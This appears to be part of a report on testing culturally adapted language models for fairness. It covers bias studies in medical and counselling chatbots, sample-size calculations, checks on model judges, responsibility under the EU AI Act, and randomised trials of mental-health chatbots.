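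Before anyone sees results, the university should then choose among the four tests of fairness from the previous section and write down its measures and limits. One limit might be that no group's share of good answers may fall more than 3 points below the base model's. A convenient measure can be the wrong one. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an American algorithm that allocated extra medical care. It used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs, and so gave Black patients lower priority than equally ill White patients.

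The next step is to compare the adapted chatbot with the base model, given the best available prompt, to see what the adaptation changed. A second comparison, with the existing service, such as an advice office with a long waiting list, shows whether students would be better off with the chatbot. The table gives invented figures for the share of students who receive a good answer.

| Language the student writes in | Existing service | Base model | Adapted model |
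|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | 66% | 75% |
| Bengali | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| Sylheti | 35% | 52% | 44% |

The adapted model beats the existing service for everyone, but Sylheti writers do 8 points worse with it than with the base model, which breaks the 3-point limit. If few students write in Sylheti, the overall average would still look like a clear success, so the university has to report each group separately, with the number of people tested and the range of uncertainty.

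It could then release the adapted model for English and Bengali only and leave Sylheti writers with the base model until it has better data. Somebody outside the development team should make that decision, ideally together with members of the affected groups.

Complaints alone are a poor way to monitor the service after release. McCalla and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents with AI in health. Bias was among the most frequently reported harms, but people seemed to report only a fraction of cases. The university could also compare how many students in each group abandon a conversation, and have reviewers regularly read a sample of conversations from students who agreed to it.

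An adaptation needs to be retested after any change to the base model, training data, prompt or router. Retesting requires a record of the exact version and, where possible, a stored copy. McCalla and colleagues couldn't repeat one of their checks on two Claude models because the versions they had tested were no longer available.

### Four levels of evidence

Good answers don't necessarily lead to good outcomes. The table separates four kinds of evidence and applies them to the case of the student who wants to leave a degree.

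| Level | What to compare between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Grades from people who know the subject and the culture | Whether the advice suits the student's family |
| Errors with consequences | Mistakes that could injure someone or cost them money | A missed threat of violence, or a wrong deadline for a refund |
| Access and continued use | Who starts, finishes and returns | Students who share a phone with relatives stop halfway |
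| Changes in users' lives | What has happened weeks or months later | Whether the student is studying, working, in debt or in touch with the family |

A model can give equally good answers to two groups, yet the groups can still have very different results. Suppose 1,000 students have parents who paid the fees from savings, and another 1,000 have parents who borrowed the money. All of them want to change course, and the model gives good advice in 80% of conversations in both groups. In the first group, 60% finish a conversation, and 70% of those who get good advice can afford to follow it. In the second, only 40% finish, because many share a phone, and only 30% of those who get good advice can afford another year of fees.

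1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 336 students helped

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 96 students helped

A test of answer quality would find no difference. The numbers still don't show how much of the gap in outcomes the chatbot caused, since students from indebted families might have done worse even without it. To find out, the university could give early access to randomly chosen members of each group and compare them with the others in their group.

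The three health studies described below, from 2025 and 2026, tested models on written cases, questions or recordings. They provide evidence about the models' answers and possible errors, but none followed patients to see whether a model's output changed their care or health. Trials of counselling chatbots, covered in the next section, can measure symptoms directly.

### Changing only who the patient is

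McCalla and colleagues used the paired test described earlier for caste, in which only the person changes. They applied it to 1,152 short case descriptions, each beginning with the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income, command of English and type of area. Half of the cases clearly described anorexia nervosa, and half were ambiguous. Ten models from five families had to name the most likely diagnosis for each case.

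In the clear cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients, compared with 25.4% of White patients.

McCalla and colleagues report that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to get the depression diagnosis, but this figure is an odds ratio:

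odds = share with the diagnosis ÷ share without it

The odds of receiving the diagnosis are 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or 1.63, for Black patients and 0.248 ÷ 0.752, or 0.33, for White patients. The ratio of these odds is about 4.9, and the published odds ratio of 6.09 is also adjusted for the other traits and for differences between models. Black patients received the diagnosis 2.5 times as often as White patients.

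Diagnoses also varied with the combination of race and gender. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, so about half of the answers for White men must have been depression. Among men, Black patients had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White patients (odds ratio 0.48), so the overall gap between Black and White patients comes from the women. For anorexia, Latine men received the diagnosis in 7 of 720 answers and Latine women in 99, although in the other groups men received it more often than women.

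Ten models that often disagreed with one another produced a result of 0 out of 720, which is extreme enough to be a reason to check the case texts. The paper describes the ambiguous cases as including patients who seem preoccupied with monitoring what they eat, but the one it prints in full is about an adolescent who denies any preoccupation with food or weight. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within every pair. If some groups nonetheless got one wording more often, that could explain part of the difference.

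The ambiguous cases also have no agreed correct diagnosis, so the experiment can show inconsistent treatment but not which patients the models misdiagnosed. Requiring a single diagnosis may have exaggerated the gaps, because the models couldn't list alternatives. The models were also fairly old, and included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but no GPT-5 or Gemini model. Few real users would begin by stating their race, income and type of neighbourhood.

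To check an adaptation, the university could put each pair of requests to both the base model and the adapted one. What matters then is how much the adaptation changed the gap:

change = gap in the adapted model − gap in the base model

A model can use polite wording and still fail such a test. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds, differing in only one respect, had the higher risk of obesity. In the comparisons, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions, although all seven had avoided stigmatising language every time in a separate set of questions about a single child. Children from poorer families do have higher obesity rates in many places, but the prompts stated that all other conditions were equal. Models from Western companies tended to choose the rural child and models from Chinese companies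 the urban one, even though every prompt was in English. An adapted version of one of these models may keep the original's assumption about whether rural or urban children are at higher risk.

Developers of medical chatbots can reuse some existing tests. EquityMedQA, which Pfohl and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of seven sets of medical questions designed to draw out biased answers. Three benchmarks from 2025 cite it. *FairMedQA* tests for bias in medical question answering, and *MEDEQUALQA* does so with counterfactual cases, which change who the patient is to see what else changes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* compares the decisions of models and humans when non-clinical details change. Developers can take methods and questions from these tools, but they still need questions about the groups their own users belong to, as with the localised bias tests for India.

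### Tests across languages

Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, tested whether models recognise severe depression equally well in English, Spanish and Dutch. Participants in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam spoke about something they were looking forward to in the coming week and filled in a standard symptom questionnaire. The team transcribed the recordings by computer, then used classifiers built on seven older language models to try to separate people with high symptom scores from people with low ones.

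The table shows results for four of the models. Each score is the average of the percentage of high-symptom cases the classifier got right and the percentage of low-symptom cases it got right. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | English, ages not balanced | Spanish, ages not balanced | English, ages balanced | Spanish, ages balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 62.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 | 59.8 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
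| BERT | 62.0 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA | 63.5 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 59.4 |

Six of the seven models did better in Spanish than in English when the sample was not balanced by age, but all seven did better in English when it had equal numbers from four age groups. Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that accuracy was generally higher in English, but that depends on which sample one uses.

The small test sets probably explain much of the reversal. Each experiment tested on about 31 recordings (15% of 208), so one recording can move a score by roughly 3 points. In the study, a model trained on Reddit posts about mental health had a gap of about 20 points between men and women. With about 16 people of each sex in the test, three people could account for that gap.

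The data for each language also came from different people in a different city, and the transcription software may make more mistakes in one language than in another. The scores therefore can't isolate the effect of language. They also come from classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would reply to a depressed person.

A better check would combine two sets of questions. The first would contain the same questions in every language, with native speakers correcting the translations, as Hawkins and colleagues did for their 440 harmful requests. This keeps the content equal, but translated questions can miss how people talk about distress. Native speakers would write the second set from scratch.

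### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the university wants to find out whether the chatbot helps 70% of men but only 60% of women. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does, which they call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the two risks. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 people per group. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,370 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

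It takes even more people to show that the chatbot itself helps one group more than another. The university would need men and women with access, and men and women without it. To detect a 10-point difference in benefit, each of these four groups would need about 700 people.

Collecting many answers doesn't make up for testing too few people or cases. McCalla and colleagues collected 5,760 answers to ambiguous cases, but the clinical text came in only three styles and every case concerned a possible eating disorder. Their narrow margins of error therefore don't account for how the models might respond to other patients.

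With too few people, a test will often find "no significant difference" even when a large one exists. If the chatbot helps 35 of 50 men and 30 of 50 women, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +29 points. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes a very large disadvantage for women. A test of this size would miss a real 10-point gap more than 80% of the time.

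To support a claim of equality, the university has to decide beforehand how small a gap it would tolerate, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller. With a tolerance of 5 points, the usual method requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −5 and +5. If the chatbot really helps 70% of both groups, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,440 people per group

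A university with 200 Bangladeshi students can't meet that standard. It should report the interval and say that the question remains open.

### Small and overlapping groups

A team can recruit a higher proportion of people from a small group than the group's share of users, and combine results from several months if the model hasn't changed. It can also write hundreds of test cases about a group with few members. When serious errors are rare, it makes sense to read every one. If reviewers find no such errors among 40 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

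Statisticians often steady a small group's result by moving it towards the overall average:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w on a group's own result grows with the size of the group. If 8 of 20 Sylheti writers (40%) get a good answer, the overall rate is 70%, and w is 0.5, then the estimate for Sylheti writers is 55%. Mixing in the overall rate reduces the influence of chance, but it also makes a badly served group look better served than it was in the test. Developers should therefore publish the raw result next to the estimate.

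The number of overlapping groups grows quickly as traits are added. The six traits in the eating-disorder study make 192 combinations, so testing 353 people for each would take 67,776 people. Testing every combination at the 5% level would also produce about ten false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike. The university could instead choose a few combinations in advance, such as women whose families are in debt, with help from the people concerned. If another combination stands out, the next step is to test it again with new people.

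### Checking model judges against people from the culture

Human graders are expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Fine-tuning can make the judge's ratings less reliable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions and that automated judges were unreliable on such answers. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could also change with the choice of judge. Taraghi and colleagues checked their judge against GPT-4.1 and got similar results, which is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistakes.

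A judge that is less accurate in one language can hide a real problem or show one that doesn't exist. Suppose 20% of answers are bad in both English and Bengali. The judge catches 90% of the bad answers in English but only 60% in Bengali, and wrongly flags 5% of good answers in both languages. It would flag 22% of the English answers and 16% of the Bengali ones, even though the true rates are equal.

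English: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22% flagged

Bengali: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 16% flagged

Bengali speakers now appear to get better service, though they don't.

For this reason, raters from each group should grade a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developers can then count, for each group, how many bad answers the judge missed and how many good ones it flagged. An overall agreement rate isn't enough. For example, the judge in CultureRL agreed with researchers on 81% of answers about Chinese norms, but we can't tell from that how well it grades answers about Iraq.

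At least two people should grade each answer in the sample, because their rate of agreement is a realistic target for the judge. If two Bengali-speaking advisers agree on only 70% of answers, a judge that agrees with one of them on 70% is doing about as well as the other adviser. If the judge does clearly worse for one group than for the others, people should grade all of that group's answers.

### Who is responsible for an adapted model

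Under the European Union's AI Act, responsibility for an adapted system depends largely on what the system is for. The Act places most duties on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the organisation that developed it or sells it under its own name. Under the rule as amended in July 2026, described on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another organisation becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including one built on a general-purpose model, so that it becomes high-risk.

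The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the original provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. According to its *Recital 128* page, a high-risk system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system and undergo a new assessment.

A chatbot that discusses students' options probably isn't high-risk. If the university adapted the same model to mark exams or select applicants, both of which the Act lists as high-risk uses, it would become the provider. The company that supplied the original system would then have to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It would not have these duties if it had clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The university should therefore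 read the supplier's terms before it starts, because it could otherwise take on a provider's duties without any right to this help.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that fine-tunes such a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold for the most powerful models is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. Cultural adaptation rarely uses nearly that much. Fine-tuning all the weights on 10 million tokens takes roughly a millionth of the computation needed to train the same model on 10 trillion. A university that trains a small adapter can therefore be free of the duties for models but still fully responsible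 for a high-risk system. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and on how organisations share responsibility.

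The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, so general tips on sleep and a treatment for depression can fall under different laws even if the same model produces both. The AI Act applies alongside device law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that a provider covered by both device law and the Act's own list of high-risk uses follows the assessment procedure in device law. The Commission can also lift AI Act requirements where device law protects people equally well. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for later changes together with the device, and changes within that plan then need no new application.

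Checking results by ethnicity, religion or health requires sensitive data, whose use European law normally restricts. The 2026 regulation widens an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The exception now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. For example, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so a university that repeats its checks after every change may have to ask its students for the same details again.

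## Culturally adapted models in mental health counselling

A student who is failing a degree they didn't want may tell a chatbot about headaches, exhaustion and parents who would be ashamed of them, but never say they are depressed. A counselling model has to recognise that these can be signs of depression, because missing them can leave someone in danger without help.

### Why counselling is a hard case

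People describe distress differently across cultures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*, review research on Chinese patients, who often report physical complaints where others might report sadness. Malgaroli, Schultebraucks and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for the mental health community*, add that people in one setting may see a symptom as normal that people elsewhere would treat as a sign of illness. A model that learned about depression mainly from English text could miss it in a patient who complains of tiredness.

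Following local expectations too closely is also dangerous. Wang and colleagues explain that in China, a person's mental illness can bring shame on the whole family, which discourages people from seeking help. A model trained to endorse majority opinion might discourage them too, when it should help them plan for their relatives' objections.

Clinical records can't fully correct for this because they cover only people who received care. Wang and colleagues cite a review that put students' use of mental health services at 35% overall, but their use of outpatient care at only 5.1% in China and 7.1% in Bangladesh. Records from those two countries would contain little about the students who most need another way to get help.

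Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues at Google made an early case for checking how language models treat different groups in *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2024). They point out that much public discussion of mental health is inaccurate or stigmatising, that published research mostly represents people who are White, educated, well-off and English-speaking, and that diagnosis and care have long been unequal. They recommend fine-tuning models on carefully curated material that represents diverse populations, and comparing the results with the work of human clinicians. If tests show that a model serves some groups worse or uses stigmatising language, they say developers should fine-tune it further before release. They also recommend that developers name the populations for which they haven't shown that the model works.

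This advice does not specify how large a difference should delay a release, and further fine-tuning can create new differences, as it did with Bielik. The comparison with clinicians matters because human care is unequal too. Lawrence and colleagues cite some evidence that clinicians saw less bias in models' answers than in other clinicians' answers. Malgaroli and colleagues, however, cite a study in which models gave Black patients less empathic support.

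When Lawrence and colleagues wrote, few researchers had studied counselling by language models at all. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Applications of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, found 95 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2024. Of these, 67 dealt with detecting or screening for disorders, and only 11 with counselling or education.

### The same symptoms in Chinese and English

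The language of a message can change a model's advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy. The prompt was in English or Chinese and told the model to answer as someone from either China or the United States would. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist. The researchers collected 100 answers for each combination of model, language and country, or 800 in total.

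| Model and question | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, how depressed | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o, recommend a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, how depressed | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, recommend a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

GPT-4o's ratings of depression differed by only 1.5 points, which would hardly matter to a user. The differences in recommending a therapist were larger, especially for DeepSeek. For a friend with the same symptoms, its published averages imply a score of about 36 when the prompt was in Chinese and set in China, and about 73 when it was in English and set in the United States. The country named in the prompt had less consistent effects. GPT-4o rated the friend as slightly more depressed in the Chinese setting, while DeepSeek, when prompted in English, did so in the American one.

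The prompts asked for the answer a person from the country would give, so a low score for China could accurately reflect local reluctance to see a therapist. That can't explain the effect of language, which remained when the country was held constant. But the experiment doesn't show which language produced better advice, because no clinician judged how depressed the friend was.

The experiment also used a single short message, so the results may not hold for other symptoms. DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at 40 in all 200 answers to Chinese prompts. Jia and colleagues collected the data in July 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Developers of a bilingual service could still use the design to check an adaptation, with many more messages and clinicians' judgements for comparison.

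### A Korean model trained on replies to diaries

In *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, Han, So and colleagues (2026) adapted models with the kind of curated local data that Lawrence and colleagues recommend. The data came from Maeumpyeonuijeom ("mind convenience store"), a Korean app whose users write diary entries and receive counselling replies. AI tools helped draft the replies, and psychiatrists and clinical psychologists then reviewed and revised them. The training set had 1,558 entries with replies, from 380 users.

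The team fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. SK Telecom built A.X 4.0 Light for Korean, LG's EXAONE 3.5 works in Korean and English, and Meta's Llama 3.1 is a general-purpose model. All three are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patients' diaries wouldn't have to go to an outside company.

Han and colleagues used unusually intensive training for this small dataset, with LoRA adapters of rank 256 and 20 passes over the data. In earlier trials with lower ranks and fewer passes, the models fitted the data poorly, and their replies drifted off the subject or contained invented details. The researchers also argue that a counsellor needs a consistent tone more than variety, and that imitating the training replies closely is safe when professionals have checked every one.

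They didn't compare the settings systematically, so it isn't clear that such heavy training was necessary. Their learning rate, 0.00001, was very low. If the earlier trials used the same rate, the models may have failed to fit the data because each update was so small, not because the rank was too low.

Such heavy training is known to risk memorisation, which is a particular concern with diaries. Counselling replies often repeat what the person wrote, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their software may not have removed every name and place. They saw no obvious copying in replies to new entries but didn't test for it formally.

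The team evaluated the models on 50 entries from a later period. Ten psychiatrists, with about ten years' experience on average, read replies from the three fine-tuned models and GPT-4o in random order, without knowing which model had written each one. They rated each reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The table shows the average ratings.

| Criterion | A.X 4.0 Light | EXAONE 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
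|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the individual | 3.31 | 3.06 | 3.03 | 3.44 |
| Supportiveness | 3.39 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 3.45 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.30 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.29 |
| Safety | 3.11 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.33 |

A.X did about as well as GPT-4o on cultural appropriateness and supportiveness, with no statistically significant differences, but GPT-4o did significantly better on safety and on fitting the individual. Han and colleagues conclude that a small model fine-tuned on local data can perform comparably to GPT-4o on the first two measures, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown formal equivalence.

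They also report that A.X matched or beat GPT-4o in 84.2% of paired ratings for cultural appropriateness, but that figure includes ties. GPT-4o won the other 15.8%. Because the two models' average ratings were almost identical, A.X probably won about as often, and most pairs were probably ties.

### What the Korean ratings can show

The psychiatrists didn't rate any of the three models before fine-tuning, so the effect of the training is unknown. SK Telecom had already built A.X for Korean, and it might have scored 3.30 with only a good prompt. The other two models were fine-tuned on the same replies and scored 3.05 and 3.08, so the data alone were not enough to match GPT-4o. A base model with good Korean was apparently not enough either, since EXAONE did no better than Llama on cultural appropriateness.

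It would also have been useful for the psychiatrists to rate the professionals' own replies, which were already in the test set. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how good a rating of 3.3 is. All 16 averages in the table are close to the middle of the scale, so the psychiatrists didn't find any of the models excellent.

The study also used an old version of GPT-4o, dating from August 2024, more than two years before publication, although the team had access to GPT-5 and used it for automatic grading. The team ran GPT-4o with its default settings but tried 40 combinations of sampling settings for each small model and kept the best. We therefore can't tell from the result how A.X compares with a current general-purpose model with a carefully written prompt.

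Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have scored higher on safety because it gave cautious, generic replies that were less culturally authentic. Their own ratings give little support to this idea, since GPT-4o scored highest for fitting the individual and only 0.01 below A.X for cultural appropriateness. A model can also have a good average score despite giving a dangerous reply to someone who mentions suicide. The team rightly conclude that none of the small models is ready for unsupervised use, and recommend separate filters for self-harm and review by a human expert.

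The study could not test whether the models work equally well for women and men, because the 200 test entries came from 26 women and only two men. The training set included 267 women, 26 men and 87 people whose sex was not recorded. Han and colleagues warn that the models may have learned a tone that suits women better. Even if both men's entries were among the 50 that the psychiatrists rated, they would be far too few to show whether this happened. The team divided the data by date, so some test users may also have written training entries, which would make the test easier than one on new users. On average, the test users had symptoms of moderate depression, so the results may not apply to people with severe depression or other conditions.

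Agreement among the psychiatrists was modest. Han and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation, which is 0 when differences in ratings reflect only the raters and chance, and 1 when they reflect only the replies. For cultural appropriateness it was 0.575 for A.X and 0.211 for GPT-4o. These figures describe the average of ten raters, which is much steadier than one person's opinion. The corresponding figure for a single rater is

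single-rater agreement = r ÷ (10 − 9 × r)

where r is the figure for the average of ten. This gives about 0.12 for A.X and 0.03 for GPT-4o, so one psychiatrist's rating was a very poor guide to another's.

The psychiatrists' lower agreement on GPT-4o's replies doesn't show that the model was less consistent. Han and colleagues think agreement was lower because the replies sometimes fitted Korean norms and sometimes sounded Western. That could lower agreement if the psychiatrists paid attention to different features, but if they had recognised the same replies as fitting and the same ones as foreign, the correlation would have been higher. The correlation can also be low because all the replies were about equally appropriate, which leaves little for raters to agree on.

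GPT-5's grades differed from the psychiatrists' in ways that would have misled a developer. For cultural appropriateness, GPT-5 gave A.X 4.38 and GPT-4o 3.72, although the psychiatrists rated them almost equally. For safety, it gave A.X 3.96 and GPT-4o 3.90, although the psychiatrists rated GPT-4o higher. The small models' sampling settings had been chosen using GPT-5's grades, which may have contributed to these differences.

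Han and colleagues attribute the failure on safety to a ceiling effect, and report that GPT-5 gave the vast majority of replies a perfect 5. Their published safety averages, from 3.74 to 3.96, are high but too low for that. Given these averages and the spread of the scores, no model can have received a 5 for more than about 57% of its replies. Whatever the cause, a team that relied on GPT-5 alone would have believed that A.X was as safe as GPT-4o and culturally much better.

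### Trials that measured symptoms

Four randomised trials of counselling chatbots measured users' symptoms instead of rating the chatbots' replies. In the best-known, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, and put the others on a waiting list.

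Experts curated Therabot's training data, though it was not adapted to a particular culture. According to the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, its developers fine-tuned two openly available models on selected transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's review of the Therabot trial, reports that the project took more than 100,000 hours of human work.

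Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot's users. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. After four weeks, users' scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points, while the scores of people on the waiting list had fallen by 2.63. The 3.5-point difference is a better estimate of what access to Therabot added.

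Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,100 messages. Even at this low rate, a service that received a million messages would need nearly 500 corrections. The trial tested Therabot only with this supervision, and Dartmouth warns that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without oversight by clinicians.

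Wang and colleagues tested Psy-Bot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Chinese students in seven daily sessions. To adapt it to Chinese culture, the team consulted three experts in Chinese mental health and held focus groups with ten students, then made the language less direct, added Chinese idioms and addressed the fear of losing face. The trial had 100 students, half of them on a waiting list. Psychologists' scripts supplied about 70% of the replies and templates another 20%, so the results are little guide to how a model that writes its own replies would perform.

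*A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of STARS, a ten-session chatbot from the World Health Organization, with 344 young adults in Jordan. The protocol, *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress*, reports that the team adapted STARS to Jordan and that it follows a decision tree, so it isn't a language model. Users also received five support calls, which may account for part of the benefit.

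In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial in Israel that compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list over 12 weeks. They designed it to find out who benefits from such a chatbot, not to test a cultural adaptation. The next table compares the four trials. Effect sizes give the chatbot's advantage in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

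| Chatbot | People and comparison | Depression | Anxiety | Results for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 American adults; waiting list | 3.5 points better at 4 weeks | Effect size 0.84 at 4 weeks | By diagnosis |
| Psy-Bot | 100 Chinese students; waiting list | Effect size 0.71 at 7 days | No significant benefit | By financial stress |
| STARS | 344 young adults in Jordan; enhanced usual care | Effect size 0.61 at 3 months | Effect size 0.70 at 3 months | Similar benefit with severe symptoms |
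| Kai | 977 Israeli students; group therapy and waiting list | 1.9 points better than waiting list at 12 weeks | 2.1 points better than either at 12 weeks | By age, gender, loneliness, attachment and social support |

This evidence is weakest on how results differ between demographic groups. The National Elf Service's review breaks Therabot's results down by diagnosis, but not by sex or ethnicity. About 60% of the participants were women, 53% were non-Hispanic White, and roughly 60% had a degree. Only 106 people used Therabot, so any comparison between ethnic groups would have been very uncertain.

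Wang and colleagues report that Psy-Bot helped students with high financial stress more than those with low, but their direct test of that difference was inconclusive (P = 0.06 for depression and 0.10 for loneliness). Their stronger claim comes from a second analysis, in which they split Psy-Bot's users into groups of 27 and 23 and found a significant improvement in depression only in the group with more financial stress. Students under more financial stress also tended to be more depressed, so they had more room to improve, and this analysis left out the waiting-list group, which could have shown how much they would have improved without Psy-Bot.

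The Israeli trial comes closest to checking equity by sex, because 147 of Kai's 329 users were men. Shoshani and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on age or gender. They found that Kai reduced anxiety more among lonely students, who also used it about twice as much. But the trial can't show whether Kai works as well for Israel's minorities, because nearly 98% of the participants across all three groups were Jewish, and only 16 were Muslim and five Christian.

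None of the four trials compared an adapted chatbot with the same chatbot before adaptation. Studies of therapy for refugees and migrants give some reason to expect a benefit from adaptation. According to *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (2026), these studies show slightly larger effects and fewer dropouts when therapists adapt a treatment to the patients' culture. If the benefit for chatbots is also slight, a trial would have to be large to detect it and larger still to compare it between groups.

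The pilot trial *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compares a chatbot trained to deliver a short form of therapy with an untrained chatbot based on GPT-4o and with a group that only fills in questionnaires. A Korean trial could borrow this design by assigning some people to the fine-tuned A.X and others to the original A.X with a good prompt. Any difference in symptoms between those two groups would be due to the fine-tuning.
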